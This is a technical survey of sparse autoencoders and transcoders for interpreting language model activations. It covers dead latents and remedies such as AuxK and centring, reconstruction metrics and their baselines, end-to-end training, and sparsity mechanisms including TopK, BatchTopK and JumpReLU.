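Some of the encoder's error is unavoidable. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) considers data in which each feature is either on or off and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions plus noise. The paper proves that if a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single projection w·x + b can give the exact probability that the feature is on.

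Wet grass could be due to rain or to a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so, although the grass looks the same. Statisticians call this explaining away. Similarly, when two features overlap, an active neighbour raises a feature's score by the overlap d₁·d₂, so the encoder should subtract that amount if the neighbour is on and nothing if it is off. A tilted encoder row subtracts the same multiple of the neighbour's evidence whether or not the neighbour is on, so it can be right only on average.

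The proof covers ReLU and other designs that compare each score with a fixed threshold. It does not cover TopK, which keeps the k largest scores, because whether a TopK latent is active also depends on all the other scores. The proof also does not show how much the error matters on a language model's activations.

To test that, Vafaii and colleagues built BeFOND, a sparse coding model without an encoder. It keeps a running log-odds uᵢ for each latent, which corresponds to a probability rᵢ that the latent is on. If the noise has unit variance, the update rule simplifies to

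duᵢ/dt = dᵢ·x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) rⱼ − ½‖dᵢ‖² − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰)

The first term is the evidence for latent i, as in an ordinary encoder. The second removes evidence that other latents already explain. The third corrects for the column's length, and the last pulls the log-odds back towards uᵢ⁰, their value before x is observed. The rule follows the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters.

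BeFOND learns its dictionary by the same principle, which helps with rare features. Ordinary gradient descent updates a column in proportion to how often its latent is on, so a feature found on one token in 10,000 is learned 100 times more slowly than one found on one token in 100. In a simplified analysis, Adam reduces this gap to its square root at best, so the rarer feature is still learned at least 10 times more slowly. The natural gradient removes the gap if the model's feature frequencies match those in the data.

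On Gemma-2-2B, with about 524,000 latents and 50 million training tokens, BeFOND scored 0.827 on a test of whether one can change one attribute of an entity in the subject model without changing the others. The best autoencoder with a one-pass encoder and the same training budget scored 0.748. Using one latent per concept, BeFOND classified known concepts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4%. It also outperformed a Gemma Scope autoencoder trained on 8 billion tokens, although the two used different preprocessing.

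BeFOND's way of learning the dictionary seems to matter at least as much as its extra rounds of inference. A baseline that also worked in rounds but learned its dictionary with Adam did worse than the one-pass encoders, at 0.685 and 75.1%. BeFOND used ten rounds per token in these tests, and Vafaii and colleagues list the amount of computation it needs as a limitation.

### How a latent dies

Training often leaves some dictionary entries unused, which makes the dictionary effectively smaller than its nominal width. A latent that never or almost never activates is called dead, but the threshold varies. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, while Barez and colleagues give an activation rate below 0.01% as an example. A latent for a rare feature that appears once in 20,000 tokens would be dead by the second threshold but not the first, since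 it would activate about 500 times in 10 million tokens.

Dead latents tend to stay dead because of how training assigns credit. For latent i, with encoder row wᵢ and strength fᵢ, the gradients of the reconstruction error are

decoder column: −2 fᵢ (x − x̂)

encoder row: −2 [dᵢ·(x − x̂)] x if the latent is active, and 0 otherwise

When the latent is inactive, fᵢ and both gradients are zero. If it is inactive on every input, the reconstruction error can't change its row, its column or its own bias. It can recover only if something else changes, such as the shared decoder bias or the scores of competing latents.

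Latents stop firing for several reasons. An L1 penalty pushes a latent's activation down every time it fires, which can kill the latent before training gives it a useful direction. A February 2024 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, called this problem "a constant struggle". Bricken and colleagues also list a high learning rate, small batches, repeated data and long training as factors.

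Widening the autoencoder makes the problem worse. Once some latents have captured the common patterns, the rest have less error left to reduce and fewer chances to reduce it. With 32 active latents per token, the average latent fires once in 128 tokens at a width of 4,096, but only once in 4,096 tokens at a width of 131,072. Gao and colleagues found that a larger proportion of latents died as autoencoders grew, and they cite another group's run in which only 12 million of 34 million latents survived.

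Many latents can be dead before training begins. Autoencoders with identical settings had almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this to the average activation, μ. Before training, a latent's score is

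wᵢ·x = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent whose weight on that coordinate is +0.01 gets a constant +10 from it and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the variation is roughly Gaussian, the share of latents whose score is negative on all of 100,000 inputs is

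P(dead) = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.001% at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches one half. Under TopK the losses are heavier, because the same few latents with large constant scores win on every input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for permanently negative scores and 0.89 for latents that never won a place in the top k.

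Starting the decoder bias at the centre of the data and subtracting it from the input reduces the number of dead latents. Bricken and colleagues had already done this for other reasons. In AlphaFold3, it cut the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5%. Training can also learn the bias, but slowly. With artificial activations at γ of 30 or more, the bias had moved only 50–70% of the way to the centre after 2 million steps. On ESM3, a protein model, a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

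Centring failed on Evo1, a genomic model, where 58% of latents were still dead after training. Four directions out of 4,096 held 99% of the variance, so only latents that lined up with those directions could compete. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in all directions solved this. In language models, an off-centre mean is probably a minor cause of dead latents, since Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without any on every language model they tried. Competition and sparsity pressure more likely explain the dead latents in very wide dictionaries.

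### Bringing latents back

Bricken and colleagues used resampling. They periodically found latents that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Every 1,000 steps, Mendoza-Smith's version finds latents that fired on fewer than five of the last 256,000 activations. It takes the activation in the current batch with the largest error and points the latent's column along that error. It then copies the column into the encoder row and sets the latent's bias to zero.

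Resampling lowered the loss for Bricken and colleagues and gave them more latents that looked interpretable. But many latents still fired only about once in 10 million tokens, and almost none of these were interpretable. In Nanda's replication, counting dead latents would have missed the problem, because none were completely dead but more than half fired extremely rarely. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input.

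Initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose takes less work than resampling, because it needs no intervention during training. Anthropic's team combined this initialization with several other changes and stopped resampling. In April 2024, the team reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, but it did not test each change separately.

Gao and colleagues combined the transpose with an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents a task of their own. It works as follows:

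1. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the error, e = x − x̂.
2. Flag every latent that has been silent for 10 million tokens.
3. Among the flagged latents, keep the 512 with the highest scores on x and set the rest to zero. Call the result z.
4. Use their decoder columns to predict the error: ê = W_dec z.
5. Add the squared distance ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss, multiplied by 1/32.

The selected latents now receive a gradient, which turns them towards whatever the active latents fail to reconstruct. A selected latent is no longer dead once it scores high enough to be included in the main code. This adds only about 10% more computation, because the encoder has already computed the scores.

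Gao and colleagues tested the transpose and AuxK in an ablation on GPT-2 small, using an autoencoder with about 2 million latents, 32 of them active per token. With neither measure, up to 90% of latents died. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose early and then generally fell, and the two together accounted for most of the improvement. The transpose also substantially reduced the reconstruction error in a narrower dictionary.

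AuxK has since been used outside language models. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on a model of signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Without AuxK, 286 latents were dead at the end of training, while none were dead with it at any of the nonzero weights they tried. Reconstruction hardly changed, as expected given that the finished dictionary captured 99.4% of the variance. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that having many dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse in large dictionaries. Reviving latents therefore improves reconstruction only if there is enough error left for them to explain.

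The auxiliary loss, AuxK, does not always revive dead latents. Simon and colleagues applied a ReLU before the auxiliary step, so a latent with a permanently negative score still got no gradient. In one layer of ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 25% and then stopped improving, while centring kept it near zero. AuxK also takes longer to revive latents when the code is very sparse and the dictionary is wide. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), some of the sparsest autoencoders ran out of data before all their latents had recovered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found more dead latents at 15 active latents per input, even with the auxiliary loss. Those latents still fired occasionally, which suggests training had settled on a poor solution.

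Two later remedies, both from Anthropic's January 2025 setup, act on every latent. The first sets each latent's initial bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input, whatever the dictionary's width, and also compensates for an off-centre mean. The second adds a small penalty on silent latents, which pushes their scores back up during training. Anthropic's team found both important but had not tested the choices extensively.

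Brzozowski and Chung instead force the dot product of each latent's row and column to equal 1 throughout training. They train a free vector aᵢ and compute the encoder row from it:

wᵢ = aᵢ + [(1 − aᵢ·dᵢ)/‖dᵢ‖²] dᵢ

This adds just enough of the column to the row to make wᵢ·dᵢ = 1, and the row can still vary in every direction perpendicular to the column. In ReLU autoencoders with about 4,000 latents, the share of dead latents fell from roughly 20% to near zero without an auxiliary loss. The method also worked for two TopK designs with about 65,000 latents, and dictionaries trained from different random seeds became more alike. Brzozowski and Chung tested it on two subject models, the larger being Gemma 2 2B.

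## What does the reconstruction objective reward, and what does it miss?

Latents are worth keeping alive only if they learn something useful, and what they learn depends largely on the reconstruction objective. Researchers use the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² to train an autoencoder and variants of it to evaluate the trained model.

### Scores and their baselines

Because squared error grows with the scale of the activations, researchers usually divide it by the error of a trivial baseline that outputs the average activation, μ, for every token:

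FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

explained variance = 1 − FVU

Here E is an average over tokens, and FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained. An explained variance of 0 means the autoencoder does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it reconstructs every activation exactly.

The choice of baseline affects how accurate an autoencoder appears. Suppose μ has length 10 and the activations typically lie at a distance of 1 from it. An autoencoder that always outputs μ has an explained variance of 0. If we instead divided its squared error by the activations' mean squared length of 101, its error would appear to be only about 1%.

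Errors can also be large when explained variance is high, because explained variance is based on squared distances. At 80% explained variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.2, so the typical error is √0.2, or about 45%, of the activations' spread around their mean. The typical error is still 32% of the spread at 90% explained variance, and 10% at 99%. On the task prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the FVU of Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22, where the typical error was therefore 73% of the spread.

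Explained variance ignores what the subject model does with its activations. For that, researchers look at the prediction loss L when reconstructions replace the activations. L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It leads to two scores:

delta LM loss = L(x̂) − L(x)

loss recovered = [L(0) − L(x̂)] / [L(0) − L(x)]

Loss recovered is (L(0) − L(x̂)) / (L(0) − L(x)), where L(x) is the loss of the untouched model, L(x̂) is the loss with reconstructions, and L(0) is the loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If L(x) is 2.0, L(x̂) is 2.5 and L(0) is 12.0, the loss recovered is 95%, but the 0.5 increase in loss (the delta LM loss) means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by 39%.

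In 2024, Gao and colleagues showed that this score can make reconstructions look better than they are. When they replaced the activations at one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the loss recovered was 98.2%. But they calculated that a language model could reach the same loss with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows, and the last small improvements take most of the compute. The compute measure is easier to interpret, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in similar models, which few people outside the developer know.

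### Why common directions come first

If the dictionary leaves out a feature that is present on a small fraction p of tokens, with strength s, in a direction that no other feature shares, the average squared error rises by about ps². A feature with strength 2 on one token in 100 contributes 0.04. A feature with strength 10 on one token in a million contributes 0.0001, which is 400 times less. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents therefore reduces its error more by representing the common feature, even if the rare one determines the model's answer whenever it appears.

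Squared error also treats all directions as equally important, although the subject model does not. We can measure the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small error e = x − x̂,

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how strongly the predictions depend on each direction. Squared error is eᵀe, which amounts to assuming that F is the same in every direction.

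The reconstruction objective rewards capturing variance, even when that variance hardly affects the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a clear case of this in GPT-2 small. Before layer 10, the direction with the most variance is almost exactly the one that distinguishes the first token of a text from the rest. At later positions, replacing the value along this direction with one from another text changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 30 highest-variance directions. A standard autoencoder nevertheless had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's predictions had only two latents in that cluster.

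Reconstruction scores and delta LM loss don't always improve together in ordinary evaluations either. When He and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 80 to 160, explained variance hardly changed but delta LM loss generally improved. Gao and colleagues found that squared error and delta LM loss fell together in a regular way when only the width changed. But at the same squared error, TopK autoencoders harmed GPT-2's predictions less than other designs. Squared error is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing widths of one design at a fixed sparsity, but a weaker one for comparing different designs.

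When compute is limited, reconstruction can look converged while dictionaries trained from different random seeds are barely more similar than would be expected by chance, according to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*.

### What is in the leftover error?

Researchers who trace how latents combine to produce an output often have to include the error vector e as an unexplained term. Karvonen (2025) notes in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that this term is often among the most important contributors to the output.

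Some of this error may come from features that the dictionary lacks. If no latent covers a direction d, the error contains (d·x)d, which is a linear function of the activation x. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of the error a linear map could predict from the activation. They fitted the maps on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on another 97,000.

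Linear maps from the activation x to the error vector predicted 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. A separate linear fit predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, so one can usually tell from an activation how badly the autoencoder will reconstruct it. Larger autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but this explains only part of why the error was predictable. If the maps had only been correcting for length, the predicted error would have pointed along x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

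Engels and colleagues call what remains after the linear correction the nonlinear error:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

where B is the fitted map and R² is the share of the variance in x that x̂ + Bx captures. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, this share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew wider at a fixed sparsity. The total error shrank only because its linear part did. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although there were fewer autoencoders to compare. If it stays constant in the middle layers, widening the dictionary will never remove it. This fits with the finding by Gao and colleagues that their curves for error against width fitted much better with a constant term.

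The nonlinear error does not come only from the encoder. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search over the same dictionary, the total fraction of variance unexplained fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part was almost unchanged. Both parts of the error raised the subject model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not just noise with no effect on the model's output.

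The makeup of the nonlinear error is less clear. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.59 for the nonlinear part and 0.54 for the linear part, and the latents from the nonlinear part were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. They suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features than the linear part and may consist of nonlinear functions of features. However, these differences are small, and Gao and colleagues had suggested unstructured noise as one reason for a constant term.

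The evidence about the linear part of the error is better. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with autoencoders trained only on clinical text. The specialised autoencoders left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This suggests that some of the linear error in a general autoencoder comes from features it could have represented if it had fewer subjects to cover.

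Researchers have also disagreed about whether the errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstruction errors raised the prediction loss more than random changes of the same length, and called the errors pathological, as Engels and colleagues recount. In later experiments by other researchers, the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. Purely random changes may make the errors look unusually harmful by comparison, because real activations hardly vary along most random directions and later layers may make little use of them.

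### Training on the model's predictions

If predictions matter more than activations, an obvious remedy is to train on the predictions. In end-to-end training, Braun and colleagues insert the reconstruction into the subject model, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and compare the resulting predictions ŷ with the original predictions y:

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

The second term is the usual L1 penalty with weight φ. This loss does not require x̂ to resemble x, so the inserted vector could produce the right predictions through computations that the model does not normally use. A second version therefore also penalises differences at later layers:

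loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁ + β/(N − l) · Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

The autoencoder sits at layer l of N, aₖ is the original activation at a later layer k, âₖ is the activation at layer k after the insertion, and β weights the new term.

For a given number of active latents, both versions had less than 45% of the standard autoencoder's delta LM loss. The table compares three autoencoders from layer 6 of GPT-2 small with similar losses:

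| Trained on | Active latents per token | Live latents | Delta LM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The worry about unusual computations was justified. At positions after the first token, reconstructions from the autoencoder trained on predictions alone averaged only 31% of the length of the real activations. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so short vectors can still lead to good predictions. Activations at later layers were far from the originals, and different random seeds produced quite different latents. Adding the later-layer term largely fixed both problems, and at equal sparsity the latents were about as interpretable as standard ones.

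Training on predictions makes delta LM loss a less independent test, because it is close to the training target. Braun and colleagues accept this because they think a good explanation of a network should account for the network's performance.

End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long on GPT-2 small. The difference can be much larger elsewhere, because each autoencoder needs its own forward and backward passes through the full subject model and can't use stored, shuffled activations. Karvonen estimates that collecting activations for six autoencoders at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute.

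Karvonen's alternative is to train on squared error as usual and switch to a combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½ [‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL], with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

Training recomputes the ratio α for every batch. If the squared error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.001, α is 200 and both terms equal 0.2. The total is therefore the same as before the switch, so an existing sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight. Training has to treat α as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out.

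This short finetune reduced delta LM loss by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, it matched or beat full end-to-end training, but it did worse with 20. Much of the error seems easy to correct, since a rank-2 adjustment to the autoencoder's weights achieved more than half of the improvement.

McDougall and colleagues used a more general form to finetune some of the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders:

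loss = (MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸)

MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and β is the weight of the prediction term (KL) relative to it. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and 1 gives Karvonen's loss. With β at 3, the KL term makes up three quarters of the total loss.

Improving the model's predictions did not consistently improve the latents. On SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen found that finetuning made ReLU autoencoders better at isolating known concepts but worse at removing spurious correlations from a classifier. For TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. Full end-to-end training gave lower scores on several tests, including feature absorption, despite a similar delta LM loss. Karvonen suggests that these tests may give higher scores to tidy latents than to ones that are faithful to the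 model's computation. A short finetune takes little compute and helps when running the model on reconstructions, but there is less reason to use it just to find interpretable latents.

### Transcoders: imitating a layer

An autoencoder trained on an MLP's output can describe what the layer adds to the residual stream, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder has the same sparse design and a different target. It takes the MLP's input x and tries to predict the MLP's output y:

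ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖²

In a transcoder, each latent's encoder row describes the input pattern the layer detects, and its decoder column describes the output the layer produces in response. McDougall and colleagues explain that this makes transcoders useful for tracing computations. With attention patterns held fixed, the direct connection from one transcoder latent to another is linear.

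A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec + W_skip x

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) added a skip connection to transcoders because a sparse code can imitate only part of what an MLP does. For small changes in its input, an MLP behaves like a linear map, usually of fairly high rank, but a transcoder with 32 active latents behaves like one of rank 32 at most. The skip connection can handle the linear part of the computation, leaving the latents to model the rest.

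They compared the three designs with 32 active latents per token. Detection accuracy measures how well a language model can tell, from a description of a latent, which passages activate it:

| Subject model | Score | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M | Rise in prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
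| Gemma 2 2B | Detection accuracy | 75.8% | not tested | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rise in prediction loss | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

Plain transcoders were more interpretable than autoencoders but hurt the model's predictions slightly more, while skip transcoders were better on both measures. Paulo and colleagues conclude that researchers should use transcoders instead of autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. But some of the improvement comes from W_skip, a dense matrix that isn't described by any latent. Autoencoders and skip transcoders had about the same sparse probing results and feature absorption.

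Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared the two targets by training a transcoder and an autoencoder on a small language model whose MLPs use exactly 8 of 8,192 neurons on each token. Each neuron adds a known vector to the output, so the learned vectors can be checked against the true ones. The transcoder explained 99% of the variance and the autoencoder 96.2%, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder.

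The autoencoder does worse than the transcoder, even though it receives the vector it has to output, because it must infer from a 256-dimensional sum which 8 neurons produced it. The transcoder instead receives the input that those neurons responded to. The test also suits transcoders unusually well, since this MLP has the same form as the transcoder and a perfect copy is possible.

In ordinary models, imitating a layer's output does not ensure that every latent matters to the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and passed their output through a learned linear map. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it left much more of the variance in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant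 to the model's behaviour. Part of the difference may be due to the linear map, which they trained on KL divergence as well as reconstruction. Karvonen's results suggest that a small correction of this kind can also help a learned dictionary.

Many transcoder latents were also close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for more than half of all latent activations. The other latents varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's local behaviour less closely, but they represented some concepts that single neurons don't. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected it. The latent activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron almost never did.

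## How is sparsity enforced, and how sparse should the code be?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both need a mechanism to keep most of their latents at zero. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active per token. Slightly weakening an active latent usually leaves this count unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot minimise it directly.

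### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The L1 penalty replaces the count with the sum of the latents' strengths, which does have a gradient. The trouble is that it pushes down strong activations as well as weak ones. Take a single latent whose column has length 1 and whose true strength on some token is 2. With λ = 0.5, training minimises

(2 − f)² + 0.5f

If a feature's correct strength is 2 and the autoencoder assigns it strength f, the loss with a sparsity penalty of 0.5f is (2 − f)² + 0.5f. The derivative, −2(2 − f) + 0.5, is zero at f = 1.75. The loss there is 0.9375, compared with 1.0 at the correct strength, so training settles on 1.75 instead of 2. In general, with a penalty of λf, a true strength a becomes a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. Researchers call this underestimation "shrinkage".

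The penalty's strength, λ, controls both which activations become zero and how much the others shrink. Suppose overlap with other features gives the latent a score of up to 0.5 on tokens where its own feature is absent. A penalty strong enough to remove these false positives (λ = 1) also subtracts 0.5 from every genuine activation. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.5 would remove them too, but it would likewise reduce a score of 2 to 1.5.

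In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder into two parts. A gate determines whether each latent is active, and a second calculation, with its own bias, sets the strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's scores. In the example, the gate can subtract 0.5 when determining whether the latent is active, while the strength stays at 2. But the gate is an on-off switch and passes back no gradient, so training needs an extra task: reconstructing the activation from the gate's scores alone. The design also still uses L1 as a stand-in for the number of active latents.

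### Fixing the count

Gao and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Apart from the auxiliary loss for dead latents, the autoencoder trains on reconstruction error alone, so no penalty shrinks the scores it keeps. A researcher who wants 32 active latents sets k to 32, whereas finding the right λ for an L1 penalty may take several training runs.

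Discarding low scores also seems to remove false positives. Gao and colleagues described latents by the token patterns that activate them. The descriptions of TopK latents covered over 1.5 times the share of activations that the descriptions of ReLU latents did, with only slightly lower precision.

A different weakness of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however much or little the token's activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead, keeping the n × k largest scores across all n tokens.

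Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1 on the first and 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.5 on the second. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded scores, which is 10.1. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. The error falls to 1.35, and the average L0 is still 2.

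The number of active latents varied from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the start-of-text token, which is the same in every text.

After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, so that a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest score the batch rule keeps in each. A latent is active if its score is above this threshold.

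That threshold is the same for all latents, although some may need a higher one than others. The encoder's biases can compensate, but lowering a latent's bias by 0.5 also lowers its activation by 0.5, which brings back a form of shrinkage.

### A learned threshold for each latent

JumpReLU, which came out a few months before BatchTopK, gives each latent its own threshold θ. A score z passes through unchanged if it is above θ and becomes zero otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train the thresholds by penalising the count itself:

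loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents. If a single latent can reconstruct an activation exactly with strength f, leaving it off costs f² in squared error and turning it on costs λ. Firing therefore pays only when f² exceeds λ, and the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71, and a strength of 2 stays at 2.

Ordinary gradient descent can't find this threshold, θ. If θ rises from 0.500 to 0.501, the loss jumps for a token whose score lies between those values but doesn't change for a token whose score is 2 or 0.1. On any given batch, the loss is flat in θ between these jumps, so its derivative there is zero and gradient descent doesn't move θ.

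Averaged over all possible activations, however, the loss changes smoothly. Raising θ slightly turns off the latent on tokens that score just above it. Each of these tokens adds θ² to the squared error and saves λ. If p(θ) is the density of scores at the threshold, the slope of the average loss in the single-latent case is

(θ² − λ) · p(θ)

This is zero at θ = √λ, as it should be.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope with a straight-through estimator, which replaces a derivative that is zero or undefined with an invented one. This changes the gradient calculation but not the autoencoder's output. If a score lies within ε/2 of the threshold θ, the estimator sets the derivative with respect to θ to −θ/ε for the latent's strength and −1/ε for the count. For all other scores, it sets both derivatives to zero.

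Suppose θ and λ are both 0.5, ε is 0.1, and 10 of 1,000 tokens score close enough to the threshold to count, five on each side. The latent is off for the five tokens just below the threshold, so their error is about 0.5. For each of them, the reconstruction term adds about 5 to the gradient and the penalty subtracts 5. The five tokens just above have no error, so each contributes only the penalty's −5. The average over all 1,000 tokens is −0.025, which matches the formula's (0.25 − 0.5) × 0.1. Gradient descent therefore raises the threshold towards 0.71.

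A small ε gives a noisy estimate because few tokens fall in the window, while a large ε includes tokens too far from the threshold to be relevant. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set ε to 0.001 after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of 1. In their setup, the penalty affects only the thresholds, and the other weights are trained only on reconstruction error, as in TopK.

The cost of this design is that the researcher again has to find the λ that gives the desired L0. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues therefore used a quadratic penalty around a target L\*:

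loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (2/L\*) · (‖f‖₀ − L\*)²

The slope of this penalty with respect to the number of active latents, ‖f‖₀, is 4λ(‖f‖₀/L\* − 1). With a target L\* of 100, the slope is 0.8λ at 120 active latents, zero at 100 and −0.8λ at 80. Unlike the original penalty, whose slope is always λ, this one lowers the thresholds when too few latents are active.

Setting a target for L0 is less reliable than fixing the number of active features. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a similar penalty and a target of 256, and added random noise to the scores. L0 was 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels, and 30% over the target at another.

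### Which design reconstructs best?

Comparisons between designs only make sense at the same L0, since allowing more active latents almost always improves reconstruction. Matching L0 is easy for TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders. For L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders, researchers usually train several versions and compare those with the closest L0, or compare curves of error against L0. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead adjusted the penalty's weight automatically during training until each autoencoder reached a chosen L0.

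The main results on language models are:

| Comparison | Subject model | Result at similar L0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK and ReLU with L1 | GPT models | TopK better, by more at larger widths | Gao and colleagues |
| TopK and Gated | GPT models | Similar reconstruction | Gao and colleagues |
| JumpReLU and Gated | Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU better | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
| JumpReLU and TopK | Gemma 2 9B | Equal, or JumpReLU slightly better | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
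| BatchTopK and TopK | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK better | Bussmann and colleagues |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | GPT-2 small | BatchTopK better | Bussmann and colleagues |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Gemma 2 2B | Mixed | Bussmann and colleagues |

In the mixed case, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at every L0 tested (about 16, 32 and 64), but it had the lower delta LM loss only at an L0 of about 16.

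JumpReLU and BatchTopK both perform well, and clearly better than the ReLU design with an L1 penalty. Which of the two does better depends on the subject model, the L0 and the measure. Some of the gaps may also be due to imperfectly matched L0. Bussmann and colleagues criticise the JumpReLU paper for comparing autoencoders with noticeably different L0, but they had only three JumpReLU autoencoders per subject model themselves.

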